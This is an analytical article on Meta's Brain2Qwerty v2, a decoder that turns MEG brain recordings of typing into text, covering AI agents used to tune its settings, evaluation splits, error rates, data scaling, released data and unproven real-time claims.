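A system like this has many settings that training does not determine, from the learning rate to the wording of the language model's prompt. The team used AI agents, language models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer, to make some of these choices. Three independent agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were told to lower the error rate. They could edit the decoder's code, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next.

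According to The Decoder, the agents found three techniques that worked for all the volunteers:

- **Label smoothing** makes the training targets slightly less certain. Instead of giving the correct answer a probability of 1, the researchers might give it 0.91 and divide the rest among nine alternatives. This discourages a network from becoming overconfident, which is useful when the signal is noisy. The technique was already in use for MEG: *MEGConformer* used it in a network that detects speech.
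- **Modality dropout** hides one type of input at random during training. In v2, the types are presumably the characters and the word vectors. If the characters are sometimes missing, the language model has to learn to use the word vectors as well.
- **Shorter prompts** cut down the instructions that accompany each example. A model that has trained on thousands of examples of a task has little need for a long description of it.

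All three changes are simple, and at least the first two were established methods. The agents contributed by finding which known ideas worked in this system.

The agents beat a standard optimisation method by a clear margin, though The Decoder's article does not give the size of the margin or how much each technique contributed. Standard methods usually search through settings that a researcher listed in advance, such as learning rates and layer sizes. They cannot add modality dropout unless someone has programmed it as an option. An agent that can edit code can try more kinds of improvement, so the result may be due as much to this freedom as to better judgement about what to try.

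A much larger study suggests why that freedom could matter. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two AI agents ran over 27 days to improve a system for detecting collisions in dashcam video. The choice of architecture, the basic design of the network, accounted for 94% of the differences in performance, far more than tuning the settings of a given design. The task did not involve brain signals, and the agents chose from a fixed set of 108,000 combinations, so the figure would not carry over directly to v2.

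The agents did badly when the v2 team gave them an open-ended task. They changed the code extensively, and most of their computing jobs crashed. A large rewrite is harder to test than a series of small edits because it can fail in many places at once. The team concluded that human research remains essential for now, but they tested only one model in one set-up, and later models may do better.

According to Meta, engineers chose the final training settings by hand. Human review at this point can catch changes that lower the error rate for the wrong reasons. An agent that runs many experiments will eventually find settings that score well on its test sentences by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when a technique helps all nine volunteers, but the safest check is to measure the final accuracy on sentences the agents didn't use in their search.

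## How accurately sentences were recovered

A decoder can score far better on sentences it has trained on than on new ones. Madishetty's facial-muscle decoder, for example, got about 1% of words wrong on its training sentences but 26% on new ones. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on sentences held out of training.

Besides their training and test sentences, many researchers keep a separate set for choosing settings. Madishetty used 8,500 sentences for training, 760 for choosing settings and 400 for one final test. Brain2Qwerty v2 needed a similar split because the AI agents ran many experiments.

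### Which sentences counted as new

Meta's announcement and the abstract by Zhang and colleagues do not specify how the team chose the held-out sentences or whether sentences from one session could be used for both training and testing. The v1 team kept similar sentences in the same split, and the v2 team has the same lead authors, so it may well have done the same. If it again held out a tenth of the material, the test set contained about 2,200 sentences.

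The split matters more for v2 than for v1 because v2 includes a large language model, which trains on the true sentences and can memorise them. If a memorised sentence appeared again in the test, the model would only have to recognise it, which takes very little information. Three letters have 17,576 possible combinations, nearly as many as the 22,000 sentences in the study, so a handful of clearly decoded letters could be enough to identify the right sentence. The score would then measure memorisation, which doesn't help a person who wants to write something new.

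Test sentences could also leak into training through the language-model adapters, which the team averaged across all nine volunteers. If two volunteers typed the same sentence and the team held it out for only one of them, the averaged adapter would still have been trained on it. Preventing this requires holding out each test sentence for every volunteer.

One result suggests that few test sentences were also in the training text. Madishetty reports that the language model lowered the WER by only about six points when it had just the encoder's characters, almost three-quarters of which were correct. If many test sentences had been in the training text, the model should have recovered most of them and lowered the WER much more.

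Madishetty checked for the problem in his own system, which also used a language model. Six of his 400 test sentences duplicated training text, and leaving them out raised the WER only from 18.53% to 18.75%. He also counted how often the language model produced the exact true sentence when that sentence was not among the candidates it was given. This never happened, so the model was not reproducing memorized sentences. The same count would be informative for v2.

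Having training and test data from the same session would affect the encoder more than the language model. A volunteer's head stays in nearly the same position throughout a session, so an encoder trained on part of a session has an advantage on the rest of it. The team would have to hold out whole sessions to find out how well the decoder works on a new day. In either case, the published accuracy is for people whose recordings were part of the training data, so it does not show how well v2 would work for someone new.

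In the test, the decoder also did not have to find where each sentence began and ended. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) treats sentence duration as a shortcut, because it helps a decoder but is hard to obtain in practice. In recordings of people listening to speech, common types of network found only 51.2% of sentence onsets on average. The start of typing may be easier to detect, since it involves a movement. Still, v2 can get a good idea of how long a sentence should be from an eight-second recording, and a practical system would have to work out the duration itself.

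### The average scores

The Decoder reports the average error rates for the encoder alone, for the encoder with the n-gram correction used in v1, and for the full system:

| | Word error rate | Word accuracy | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 45% | 28% |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 43% | 57% | 26% |
| Full Brain2Qwerty v2 | 39% | 61% | 31% |

The encoder gets more words right than its CER might suggest. If each character independently had a 28% chance of being wrong, a four-letter word would be entirely correct only 27% of the time, and the WER would be about 73%. The actual WER was 55%, which means that the errors are concentrated in some words, sentences or volunteers.

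The full system lowers the word error rate (WER) by 16 points compared with the encoder, and the much simpler n-gram model lowers it by 12.

### Why word errors fell while character errors rose

The n-gram model improves both word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER). The large language model gives the best WER but the worst CER, because a wrong guess affects the two measures differently.

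Suppose the true word is "allowed" and the encoder produces "akkowed", which has two character errors and counts as one word error. If the language model changes it to "allowed", no errors remain. If it produces "fallen" instead, the number of character errors rises to four, because turning "fallen" into "allowed" takes four single-character changes. The number of word errors stays at one because the word was already wrong.

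One good guess and one bad guess of this kind therefore cancel out in the CER, since the good one removes two character errors and the bad one adds two. The WER still improves, because only one of the two words is still wrong. A language model can lower the WER this way even if half its guesses are bad. If the bad guesses are further from the correct words, the CER rises.

The model makes such guesses because its training rewards complete, correct sentences, even when the recording gives it little to go on. The Decoder describes a striking case from the volunteer with the worst results. The true sentence was "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs":

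| True sentence | cars | are | not | allowed | on | this | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded sentence | had | she | not | fallen | down | the | stairs |

Only "not" matches. The other six words are substitutions, so the WER is six out of seven, or 86%. The CER is lower, at no more than 55%, because 18 single-character changes are enough to turn one sentence into the other and the true sentence has 33 characters. Even a complete failure gets almost half the characters right by this measure, partly because any two English sentences share many common letters.

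The decoded sentence somewhat resembles the true one. Both have seven words and almost the same number of characters, which the decoder could have estimated from the length of the recording. "Allowed" and "fallen" share the letters "all", and "this" and "the" both start with "th". The language model may have received a few correct fragments and built a different sentence around them. The result is also only half a sentence, which is odd for a language model to write unprompted, so it may derive from something in the training data.

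Zhang and colleagues consider the word error rate (WER) and the meaning of the sentence more important than the character error rate (CER), because communication depends on meaning. That is reasonable for sentences the model repairs, but when the model fails, its errors are harder to notice. Readers have no reason to doubt an incorrect output like "had she not fallen down the stairs", whereas they can tell that something went wrong in "cars are npt allowed on this rosd" and can probably guess what the writer meant.

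A small error can reverse the meaning of a sentence and still leave it fluent. If someone typed "cars are not allowed on this road" and the system produced "cars are now allowed on this road", only one character would be wrong, for a CER of 3% and a WER of 14%.

### Measuring errors of meaning

That reversal would raise the CER and the WER only slightly. The team therefore used a third measure, the semantic error rate, which is meant to measure how far the decoded sentence is in meaning from the true one. The Decoder reports that the full system did better on this measure than both the encoder alone and the n-gram version, but does not give the values or the formula.

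A common way to measure such a distance is to have a language model turn each sentence into a vector and then compare the two vectors:

semantic error = 1 − similarity(true sentence, decoded sentence)

With a measure like this, replacing "road" with "street" would count as a small error and replacing it with "stairs" as a larger one. Huang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems*, took a related approach for speech recognition and for interfaces that decode attempted speech. They matched the words of the true and decoded sentences, then used four measures to assess whether each word was exactly right and how far its meaning was from that of the correct word.

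Measures based on vectors have weaknesses too, because language models often give similar vectors to sentences about the same subject, even if one contradicts the other. "Cars are now allowed on this road" could therefore score well even if the volunteer had typed "not" instead of "now". That mistake may be worse than an obviously garbled word for a person who depends on the system to communicate. Human ratings of how often the decoded sentences would mislead someone would be a useful addition to the automatic scores.

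### How much comes from the brain signal

The language model may contribute more to a fluent sentence than the brain recording does. Researchers can test this with an ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring how much worse it performs. The v2 team did this with a text-only version that leaves out the aligner's word vectors.

Going by Madishetty's figure of about six points, this version had a WER of roughly 49%, compared with 39% for the full system. Without the word vectors, the large language model therefore did worse than the much simpler n-gram model, which had a WER of 43%.

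The likely explanation is that the n-gram model had more information about the signal. If the v2 team used the n-gram model as in v1, it could use the network's scores for every possible letter, which the text-only language model never received.

According to Madishetty, Zhang and colleagues conclude that encoder quality matters most for the final result. He reached the same conclusion about his own system, in which a decoder produced a list of candidate sentences and a language model then chose among them or rewrote them. Choosing the best candidate every time would still have left 9.3% of the words wrong, because the list did not contain the right ones. A better language model cannot reliably restore a word if the signal contains too little evidence for it.

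Other tests can show directly how many words a language model gets right by guessing. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) describes several:

- Replace the MEG recording with zeros, so that the decoder has no signal at all.
- Shuffle the recordings, so that the decoder trains and is tested on signals that belong to other words.
- Replace the words that the MEG decoder proposes with random ones, and let the language model choose among those.
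- Run the language model alone.

Neither Meta's announcement nor The Decoder's article mentions such controls for v2. The controls are less urgent because the encoder got 72% of the characters right, which it could not have done without a useful signal. But they would show how much of the 61% word accuracy comes from common words such as "the" and "not", which a language model will sometimes put in the right place by luck.

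### Differences between the volunteers

Accuracy varied widely between volunteers. The best volunteer had a WER of 22%, which Meta reports as a word accuracy of 78%. If the 39% average gives each person equal weight, the other eight averaged about 41%.

For the best volunteer, the system decoded 28% of sentences perfectly and 47% with at most one wrong word. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues rounds the second figure to "half". Meta's announcement describes it as "more than half", although 47% is less than half.

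These figures also suggest that errors tend to occur together. If every sentence had seven words, like the one about cars, and each word had an independent 22% chance of being wrong, about 18% of sentences would be perfect and 35% would have exactly one error. The actual figures were 28% and 19%, so the remaining sentences must have had several errors each. A language model could produce this pattern, because it uses the whole sentence to choose each word and one wrong guess can lead to others. However, Meta's announcement does not give the average sentence length, and with five-word sentences the expected share of perfect ones would be 29%, almost the same as the actual share.

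The Decoder gives no error rates for the worst volunteer, only the failed sentence about cars. *Text Without Typing* gives the median WER, the result of the volunteer in the middle of the ranking. The median was 66.5% when the team trained the system on each person separately and 47.8% when it combined the data from all nine. This improvement of almost 19 points shows that recordings from other people can help, but it does not by itself show that people's brain signals are alike, because combined training also used about nine times as many sentences.

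A median WER of 47.8% is hard to reconcile with an average of 39%. If both figures describe the full system, five of the nine volunteers must have had a WER of at least 47.8%, and the other four must have averaged 28% or less. The system would then have worked fairly well for one group and got about half the words wrong for the other. The worst volunteer's WER could then have been no higher than about 72%.

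The median may instead come from an earlier stage of the decoder. The encoder alone had an average WER of 55%, which is consistent with a median of 47.8% if a few volunteers had very poor results. *Text Without Typing* does not specify the stage. Either way, the 39% average is a poor guide to what a particular person could expect.

### The comparison with 8%

In its announcement, Meta compares v2's 61% word accuracy with "the 8% word accuracy from other non-invasive methods" but does not name a study. The 8% figure probably comes from earlier research that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The Decoder gives a WER of 92% to 94% for that research, which corresponds to a word accuracy of 6% to 8%.

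The fMRI study differed from v2 in both the signal and the task. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow, which are much slower than neural activity. As *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* explains, each image reflects all the words a person has heard over several seconds, so the words can't be decoded precisely one at a time. The fMRI volunteers also listened to speech, while v2's volunteers moved their fingers to type each letter. A decoder that works from fMRI can at best recover the general meaning, so it can produce a good paraphrase and still score low on word accuracy.

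Even so, 8% is not an unusually low score for decoding heard speech. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that earlier methods without surgery had not beaten chance on standard measures. Their own method scored 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as earlier work on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the decoded text shares with the true text. For comparison, the failed sentence about cars had one correct word out of seven, an accuracy of 14%, even though its meaning was completely wrong.

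The MEG study of heard sentences cited in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* is a closer comparison, since it also recorded each person for ten hours. Its character error rate (CER) was more than twice Brain2Qwerty v2's 31%, although part of that difference may be because finger movements are easier to decode than heard sentences.

The most relevant earlier system is v1, because its volunteers also typed, but its word accuracy is not well documented. The Next Web reports about 48% without giving a source, while Madishetty notes that the v1 preprint reported only character errors. *Text Without Typing* gives v1 a WER of 43%, but that figure is for the new encoder combined with v1's n-gram correction.

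The 43% word error rate is still the best available baseline, because it comes from the same volunteers and the same encoder. The aligner and the large language model raised word accuracy from that baseline's 57% to 61%. This is a gain of 4 points, or one more correct word in every 25, whereas Meta's comparison implies a gain of 53 points.

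## What more recordings would bring, and what others can use

The large language model added only 4 points of word accuracy to v1's n-gram correction, but more recordings greatly improved the encoder. According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder got roughly 50% of characters wrong after training on 20 hours of recordings and roughly 25% wrong after 90 hours. The team saw no plateau before it ran out of data.

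### How the error falls as the data grows

Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data removes about the same number of percentage points from the error:

CER(h) = CER(h₀) − b × log₂(h ÷ h₀)

Here h is the number of hours of recordings, h₀ is the starting amount, and b is the number of points that each doubling removes from the error. Going from 20 to 90 hours multiplies the data by 4.5, or 2.17 doublings. The error fell by 25 points, so b is about 11.5.

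Each doubling of the recording time costs twice as much as the one before. Going from 20 to 40 hours takes 20 more hours in the scanner, while going from 90 to 180 takes 90 more. At BCBL's lower price, those 90 hours would cost 45,000 euros, and the next doubling would cost 90,000.

If the line continued unchanged, the error would reach zero at about 405 hours. It can't actually reach zero, because some keystrokes will leave too weak a trace in the recording and volunteers sometimes press the wrong key, so the improvement must slow down at some point. The 405-hour figure is also rough. The Decoder gives the encoder's final error rate as 28% instead of 25%, which would lower b to about 10 and raise the figure to about 610 hours.

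A different curve fits the same two points. Suppose each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining error instead of a fixed number of points. To get from 50% to 25%, that share has to be about 27%. The two curves give these encoder error rates:

| Hours of recordings | Same number of points per doubling | Same share of the error per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 38% | 36% |
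| 90 | 25% | 25% |
| 180 | 13% | 18% |
| 360 | 2% | 13% |
| 720 | below zero, impossible | 10% |

Between 20 and 90 hours, the curves are never much more than two points apart, so even careful measurements in that range might not distinguish them. At 360 hours they differ by 11 points. The v2 results show that the encoder was still improving at 90 hours, but not where the improvement will level off.

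More recordings could narrow the gap between v2 and implants, which have a word error rate (WER) below 2% for typing, according to The Decoder. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that more data could "partially" bridge the gap. Meta's announcement is more optimistic and suggests that data "alone" could narrow it further. Even if both are right, a large gap could remain. The figures for 20 and 90 hours cover only the encoder's character output, so a forecast for the full system would need the same measurements for its words.

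#### What happened in larger studies

Studies with more data or more people have found that the rate of improvement can change. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026) measured how well a model could match EEG recordings to the video a person was watching, using between 10 and 1,863 people. In one test, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points with each doubling of the number of people over the whole range, but by 3.2 points above about 50 people. The researchers treat their log-linear fit as a description of the results, not as a law. The smallest group in that study was larger than v2's group of nine volunteers.

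Improvement can also stop before all the available data is used. In *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026), performance on one dataset levelled off at about 65 people, three-quarters of those available, and at about 70% of each person's recordings, or roughly two minutes. On that dataset, one of the networks did not improve at all with more data.

*iBrain* (2026) used far more data, training a model on up to 7,160 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brain. On one test of decoding movement, the model explained 88.2% of the variation with 500 hours and 91.4% with all 7,160, and gains became smaller beyond 2,000 hours. The researchers suggest that recordings from the same person and session repeat much of their information. They expect gains from more varied people and tasks as well as from more hours.

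These studies used other signals and tasks, so their turning points do not apply to typing with MEG. But they show why a straight line across 2.17 doublings is a weak basis for predicting the next two doublings.

### More hours or more people

A future team could reach 180 hours by recording the same nine volunteers for 20 hours each or 18 people for ten hours each. The v2 scaling result doesn't show which would work better, because *Text Without Typing* gives only total hours. The 20-hour point must include at least two people, since no volunteer recorded more than ten hours, but it could equally include all nine, with just over two hours each.

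The v2 recordings could help show whether training on more people makes up for having less data from each. The team could train the encoder on one to nine people, with one to ten hours from each, and compare combinations with the same total, such as ten hours from one person and two hours from each of five people.

Earlier work suggests that recording more hours per person improves decoding. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, by a team that included King and other v2 authors, compared several datasets of people listening to speech. Word decoding worked best by a wide margin on the dataset with ten hours from each of three people, although other datasets had more hours in total. But the datasets also differed in language, scanner and listening material, which could explain part of the difference.

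#### Training on one person or on all nine

The most direct evidence from v2 on the value of more recordings is that the median WER fell from 66.5% with individual training to 47.8% with combined training. It is unclear which stage of the decoder these medians describe. It could be the encoder alone, or it could be the text-only version, since Madishetty's figures put that version's WER at about 49%.

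If both medians come from the same stage, the comparison shows that a volunteer with ten hours of recordings still benefited from 80 hours of other people's. Combining people's recordings doesn't always help in brain decoding. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that combined training on fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories was no better than training on each person separately. The researchers concluded that combined training would probably require more data from each person or a much larger group.

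Training one decoder on several people's recordings has worked with implants. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a decoder trained on two large sets of recordings from people attempting to speak. For each day and dataset, a simple transformation remixes the electrode signals so that similar brain activity produces similar numbers, and a shared network then identifies the speech sounds. This decoder matched or outperformed decoders trained on one person.

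A network may be able to learn the general pattern of typing from all nine volunteers and then adjust to each one, because skilled typists make similar movements on a QWERTY keyboard and the area that controls the fingers lies in roughly the same part of everyone's brain. That would explain the v2 improvement, but so would the larger number of sentences.

#### People the decoder has never seen

Neither Meta's announcement nor the reports by The Decoder and *Text Without Typing* mention a test on someone who contributed no training data. Every published v2 score therefore seems to depend on about ten hours of recordings from the person being decoded.

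The team could run such a test without recording anyone else. It would train the system on eight volunteers, test it on the ninth, and repeat this with each volunteer left out in turn. The averaged language-model adapter would also have to exclude the person being tested. If accuracy were poor, the team could add the person's own recordings a few minutes at a time to see how much the system needs.

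Implants can work with very little training data. Jude and colleagues' typing implant decoded attempted finger movements accurately after as few as 30 calibration sentences. A v2 volunteer typed about 80 times as many. At the v2 volunteers' pace, 30 sentences would take about seven and a half minutes. Ten hours in a scanner would be hard for many patients.

### How LibriBrain100 divides its hours

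*LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) combines both ways of collecting data. It extends the earlier LibriBrain recordings of one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. That person now has 80.5 hours of recordings, and 32 other people have about 44 minutes each. The Oxford scanner is the same model as BCBL's.

| Dataset | People | Hours per person | Total hours | Task | Public |
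|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOUS | 96 | 0.8 | 81 | listening | yes |
| Le Petit Prince | 58 | 1.6 | 93 | listening | yes |
| Armeni | 3 | 10 | 30 | listening | yes |
| LibriBrain100 | 1 + 32 | 80.5 and about 0.7 | 104 | listening | yes |
| Brain2Qwerty v1 (MEG part) | 19 | about 1.1 | 21.5 | typing | yes |
| Brain2Qwerty v2 | 9 | 10 | 90 | typing | no |

Brain2Qwerty v2 has as many hours of recordings per person as the Armeni dataset, and three times as many people. LibriBrain100 has eight times as many hours from its main listener, but far fewer from everyone else.

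Mantegna and colleagues tested whether the long recording could help the other 32 people. They took MEG-XL, a network developed by two members of the team and already trained on about 300 hours of MEG from 800 people, and trained it further to recognise which of 50 words a person was hearing. An answer counted as correct if the right word was among the network's top ten choices, so random guessing would score 20%. Including the main listener's data raised accuracy for the other 32 by about 15 percentage points, and the improvement was consistent across all of them.

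The researchers then reduced the training data for some of the 32 people. Twelve kept all their data, ten kept half, and ten kept a quarter (about ten minutes each). Accuracy differed little between the groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The groups were small and contained different people, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that most of the network's ability came from other people's recordings.

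The benefit was less consistent in the other direction. Adding the 32 people's data improved the main listener's results on isolated sentences and podcasts, but slightly worsened them on the Sherlock Holmes stories, which made up most of that person's own training data. Other people's recordings may be most useful when a person has little similar data of their own.

Once enough other people had contributed recordings, a new Brain2Qwerty user might need minutes of recording instead of ten hours, but nobody has shown that ten minutes would be enough for writing sentences. Picking ten candidates from 50 words is a much easier task, and the network that did it was also given the exact time at which each word began, whereas v2 has to find the keystrokes itself.

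A competition built on LibriBrain100 tests models on people they were not trained on, a test missing from the published v2 results. Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, added eight people for whom entrants receive no training data. Entrants must predict the words these people heard with models trained only on other people. The organisers keep the correct answers secret so entrants cannot tune their models to the test.

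### What Meta and BCBL have released

Meta has released the training code for both versions of Brain2Qwerty. BCBL has released the v1 recordings, about 262 gigabytes of MEG and EEG data, on the website Hugging Face. *DECOMEG*, the accompanying description, gives the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt the recordings for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. *LibriBrain2*, the newer part of LibriBrain100, has the same licence.

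The v1 release includes the continuous recordings and logs of what each person typed and when. Code in the Brain2Qwerty release can download these files and build a table that lists every sentence, word and keystroke and when it occurred.

Withholding the MRI scans, videos and eye-tracking data protects the volunteers' privacy but makes some research harder. Without a volunteer's MRI scan, it is difficult to work out precisely where in the brain a signal came from. Outsiders also have less evidence for judging whether eye movements contributed to the decoder's accuracy without the eye-tracking data.

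The public files also list three volunteers under several identifiers because they took part in more than one MEG session. One of them appears as S5, S10 and S21, so a researcher who trained v1 on S5 and tested it on S10, intending to test it on a new person, would be testing it on the same person. BCBL lists the duplicates, and the v1 code merges them.

Early reports said that the v2 recordings would remain private until a journal had published the paper. In September 2026 Madishetty still cited the paper as a Meta technical report, and the dataset on Hugging Face covers only v1. InfoQ links the v2 code and "the training data" in the same sentence, which could suggest that the v2 recordings are available too. Their size is probably not the reason they are private, since LibriBrain100 is slightly longer and also takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

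### What outsiders can check

With the v2 code, other researchers can examine details the announcement leaves out, such as how the team filtered the signal or averaged the adapters. They can also train the v2 encoder on the v1 recordings without giving it the keystroke times.

That experiment would help test a popular explanation of the results. InfoQ quotes Tory Green, a co-founder of the company io.net, who thinks the progress from v1 to v2 came "almost entirely" from ten times more training data. The amount per person grew about tenfold, but the total grew only about fourfold, and the decoder changed as well. With 21.5 hours of recordings, v1 had a character error rate of 32%, while the v2 encoder had roughly 50% with 20 hours. This comparison is unfair to v2, because v1 had the keystroke times and an n-gram model to correct its output. The languages also differed. Still, the gap fits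 the team's view that decoding without keystroke times needs much more data. Running both decoders on the same Spanish sentences would be a fairer test.

Without the v2 recordings, outsiders cannot reproduce the 39% average word error rate, the scaling result or the benefit of combined training. They also cannot check whether test sentences appeared in training, or see how accuracy varied among the nine volunteers. Meta's announcement does not list trained models among the released material, so researchers with their own MEG scanner would have to collect a large dataset before they could try the system.

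Madishetty's work on facial muscles shows how much can depend on having both code and data. The public code he started from lacked several settings for turning the network's output into words, and it gave a WER of about 75%, although the original researchers had reported 51%. Because their recordings were available, he could find the missing settings, which lowered the WER to 41% without changing the network's design.

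Researchers have already used open recordings to examine other MEG decoders more closely. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) retrained the network used for LibriBrain100 and found that it had useful information about some words but never ranked them among its ten best guesses. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced MEG recordings of people listening to speech with artificial signals unrelated to brain activity. A decoder that processed several words together was nearly as accurate with the artificial signals as with the real ones, because it could use the timing of the words. Outsiders can try similar controls on typing with the v1 recordings, but the v2 recordings are private, so only researchers with access to them can do this for v2.

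## What was tested in real time

The accuracy figures for v2 come from recordings of sentences the volunteers had already typed. Sources disagree about whether v2 can produce text while the person is still in the scanner, which a conversation would require. Meta calls the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", and Road to VR and gmagazine repeat the claim without giving a delay or describing a live test. The Decoder, reporting on the paper, writes that real-time capability is "still missing".

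"Real time" can mean several things here. A decoder may work without keystroke times, use only signal that has already arrived, compute fast enough to keep up, or show its text to a person who is still in the scanner. The available evidence shows that v2 can work without keystroke times, but not that it can do the rest:

| Condition | v1 | v2 | Evidence for v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding without keystroke times | no | yes | accuracy on held-out sentences |
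| Using only past signal | no | not shown | the language model works on the whole sentence |
| Computing fast enough to keep up | not shown | plausible but not shown | Meta gives no timings |
| Showing text to a person in the scanner | no | not shown | Meta and The Decoder describe no online test |

Zhang and colleagues add to the confusion when they write in their abstract that v2 decodes sentences "solely from real-time" MEG recordings. Here "real-time" describes the recordings, which a researcher can still decode weeks later.

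### Decoding without keystroke times

The v1 volunteers typed an average sentence of about 38 characters in 5.7 seconds, or one character every 0.15 seconds. Each half-second window of signal therefore covered about three key presses. v1 could pick out the one to identify because each window was aligned to the keystroke time, which always put that key press 0.2 seconds into the window.

Without those times, a program could have moved the window steadily along the recording, but v1 would have produced a character at every position because it had no output for "no key". Lévy and colleagues gave it 29 possible outputs: the 26 letters, the space, one class for numbers and one for all other characters.

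The v2 encoder can use the CTC blank to output no character, and it got 72% of characters right without being given keystroke times. The news site The Decoder says asynchronous decoding removes a key barrier to real-time use, but that the system does not yet work in real time.

The Next Web reports that v2 cannot work in real time and gives two reasons. One is that the models produce nothing until the typing has finished, which seems to apply to v2. The other is the need for keystroke times, which is a requirement of v1.

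A live decoder would also have to find where each sentence begins and ends. For v2, the researchers did this by cutting the recordings into sentences.

### Using only past signal

A decoder working on a stored recording can use signal from the end of a sentence to identify a letter at the beginning, but a live decoder has to wait for the end of the sentence to do the same.

A decoder would probably need to wait only briefly after each key press to identify the key. When Lévy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the signal at single moments, accuracy was highest about 40 milliseconds after the key press. Even the full v1 window ended 300 milliseconds after the key press.

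The v2 system probably waits much longer, because each stage can depend on what comes later:

- Attention in a standard conformer covers the whole recording, so the encoder's output for the first letter can change with the signal from the last one.
- The aligner can't finish a word until the encoder has found the next space or the end of the sentence.
- Qwen3-4B receives its input for the whole sentence before it starts to write, so even the first word of its answer can depend on the last word the person typed.

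Engineers can restrict an encoder's attention to past signal and a fraction of a second of what follows. Neither Meta's announcement nor *Text Without Typing* specifies whether the v2 encoder has such a limit. Even if it does, the language-model stage still runs only after the whole sentence is complete.

The team could also run the complete system repeatedly while the person types and show a provisional sentence that changes as more signal arrives. But the team trained Qwen3-4B to produce complete sentences, so given only the signal for "cars are not", it might add words the person never intended. Training on partial sentences could reduce this problem, but the 39% word error rate does not measure how accurate such a version would be.

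Preparing the signal can also require later data. Lévy and colleagues filtered the v1 recordings to keep changes between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second, using the default settings of the MNE-Python program. The default filter is symmetrical, so it computes each value from the signal before and after that moment. At this lower limit, the filter extends about 16 seconds in each direction, although the nearest signal has the most influence. The team also rescaled the signal using its median and spread over time.

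A live system would have to use a one-sided filter and estimate the median and spread from earlier signal. Both are standard techniques, but they would change the decoder's input, so the team would have to measure accuracy again.

### Computing fast enough to keep up

Engineers often express the speed of a decoder as a real-time factor:

real-time factor = processing time ÷ length of the recording

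A decoder with a factor below 1 can keep up. With a factor of 1.2, it would need 12 minutes to process 10 minutes of signal and would fall further behind as long as the person kept typing.

Meta gives neither a real-time factor nor a delay for v2. The amount of data is manageable, however. The v1 team reduced its recordings from 1,000 readings a second per channel to 50, or about 15,000 a second across all 306 channels.

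The language model is probably the slowest stage, but a rough calculation suggests it could be fast enough for real-time use. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion weights, which take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A graphics processor has to read nearly all of them from memory to generate each piece of text. At 1,000 gigabytes a second, this would take about 8 milliseconds per piece, or less than a tenth of a second for a sentence of ten pieces. Processing the input would add some time.

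Speed may therefore be the easiest of the missing conditions to meet, but it still has to be measured. In research on implants, accuracy has sometimes improved before anyone showed that the decoder could keep up in real time. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work had made impressive gains on a public set of recordings from a paralysed person attempting to speak. Those gains required more computation, and nobody had demonstrated them in real time.

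### A delay budget for one sentence

The table estimates how long a person would wait for a sentence from a system designed like v2. The first two figures come from v1, because Meta's announcement doesn't include equivalent figures for v2. The other three are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The person types the sentence | 5.7 s | v1 average |
| The scanner records the signal that follows the last key press | 0.3 s | v1 window |
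| The system waits to be sure that the person has finished | 0.7 s | illustrative |
| The encoder and aligner run | 0.1 s | illustrative |
| The language model writes the sentence | 0.2 s | illustrative |
| Total | 7.0 s | |

Lévy and colleagues also give a typing speed of 152 characters a minute. At that speed, a 38-character sentence would take 15 seconds instead of 5.7. They probably averaged over the whole session, including reading and pauses, since 193,000 characters in 21.5 hours is 150 a minute.

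In this example, the text appears 1.3 seconds after the last key press, but the wait is much longer for the start of the sentence. The v1 sentences averaged about six words, so the person would finish typing the first word after roughly one second and see it about six seconds later.

Faster computers would barely help, because computation takes up only 0.3 of the 7 seconds. The wait to confirm that the person has finished takes more than twice as long, but shortening it would risk cutting sentences in two, because people often pause mid-sentence to think. A deliberate signal for "finished" would avoid this problem if the decoder could recognise it reliably.

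The system could still be useful with a delay of this size. Six words every seven seconds is about 51 words a minute, before allowing for errors, and people already exchange text messages a sentence at a time. The main drawback is that the person can't notice a mistake until the sentence is over.

### Showing text to a person in the scanner

In an online test, the decoder produces text during the session and the person can react to it. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes such a test with an implant. A participant, T18, copied sentences from a screen by attempting finger movements that corresponded to keyboard keys. Every 120 milliseconds, the decoder calculated the probability of each character from the preceding 300 milliseconds of signal. Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, has also used an implant to communicate outside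 formal tests, almost daily for nearly two years, according to Harrell and Card.

Meta's announcement, the abstract by Zhang and colleagues, and The Decoder's article do not describe a real-time test of v2. During the recordings, the volunteers typed without seeing any text. The final decoder was trained on those recordings, so testing it in real time would have required at least one volunteer to return to the scanner after training.

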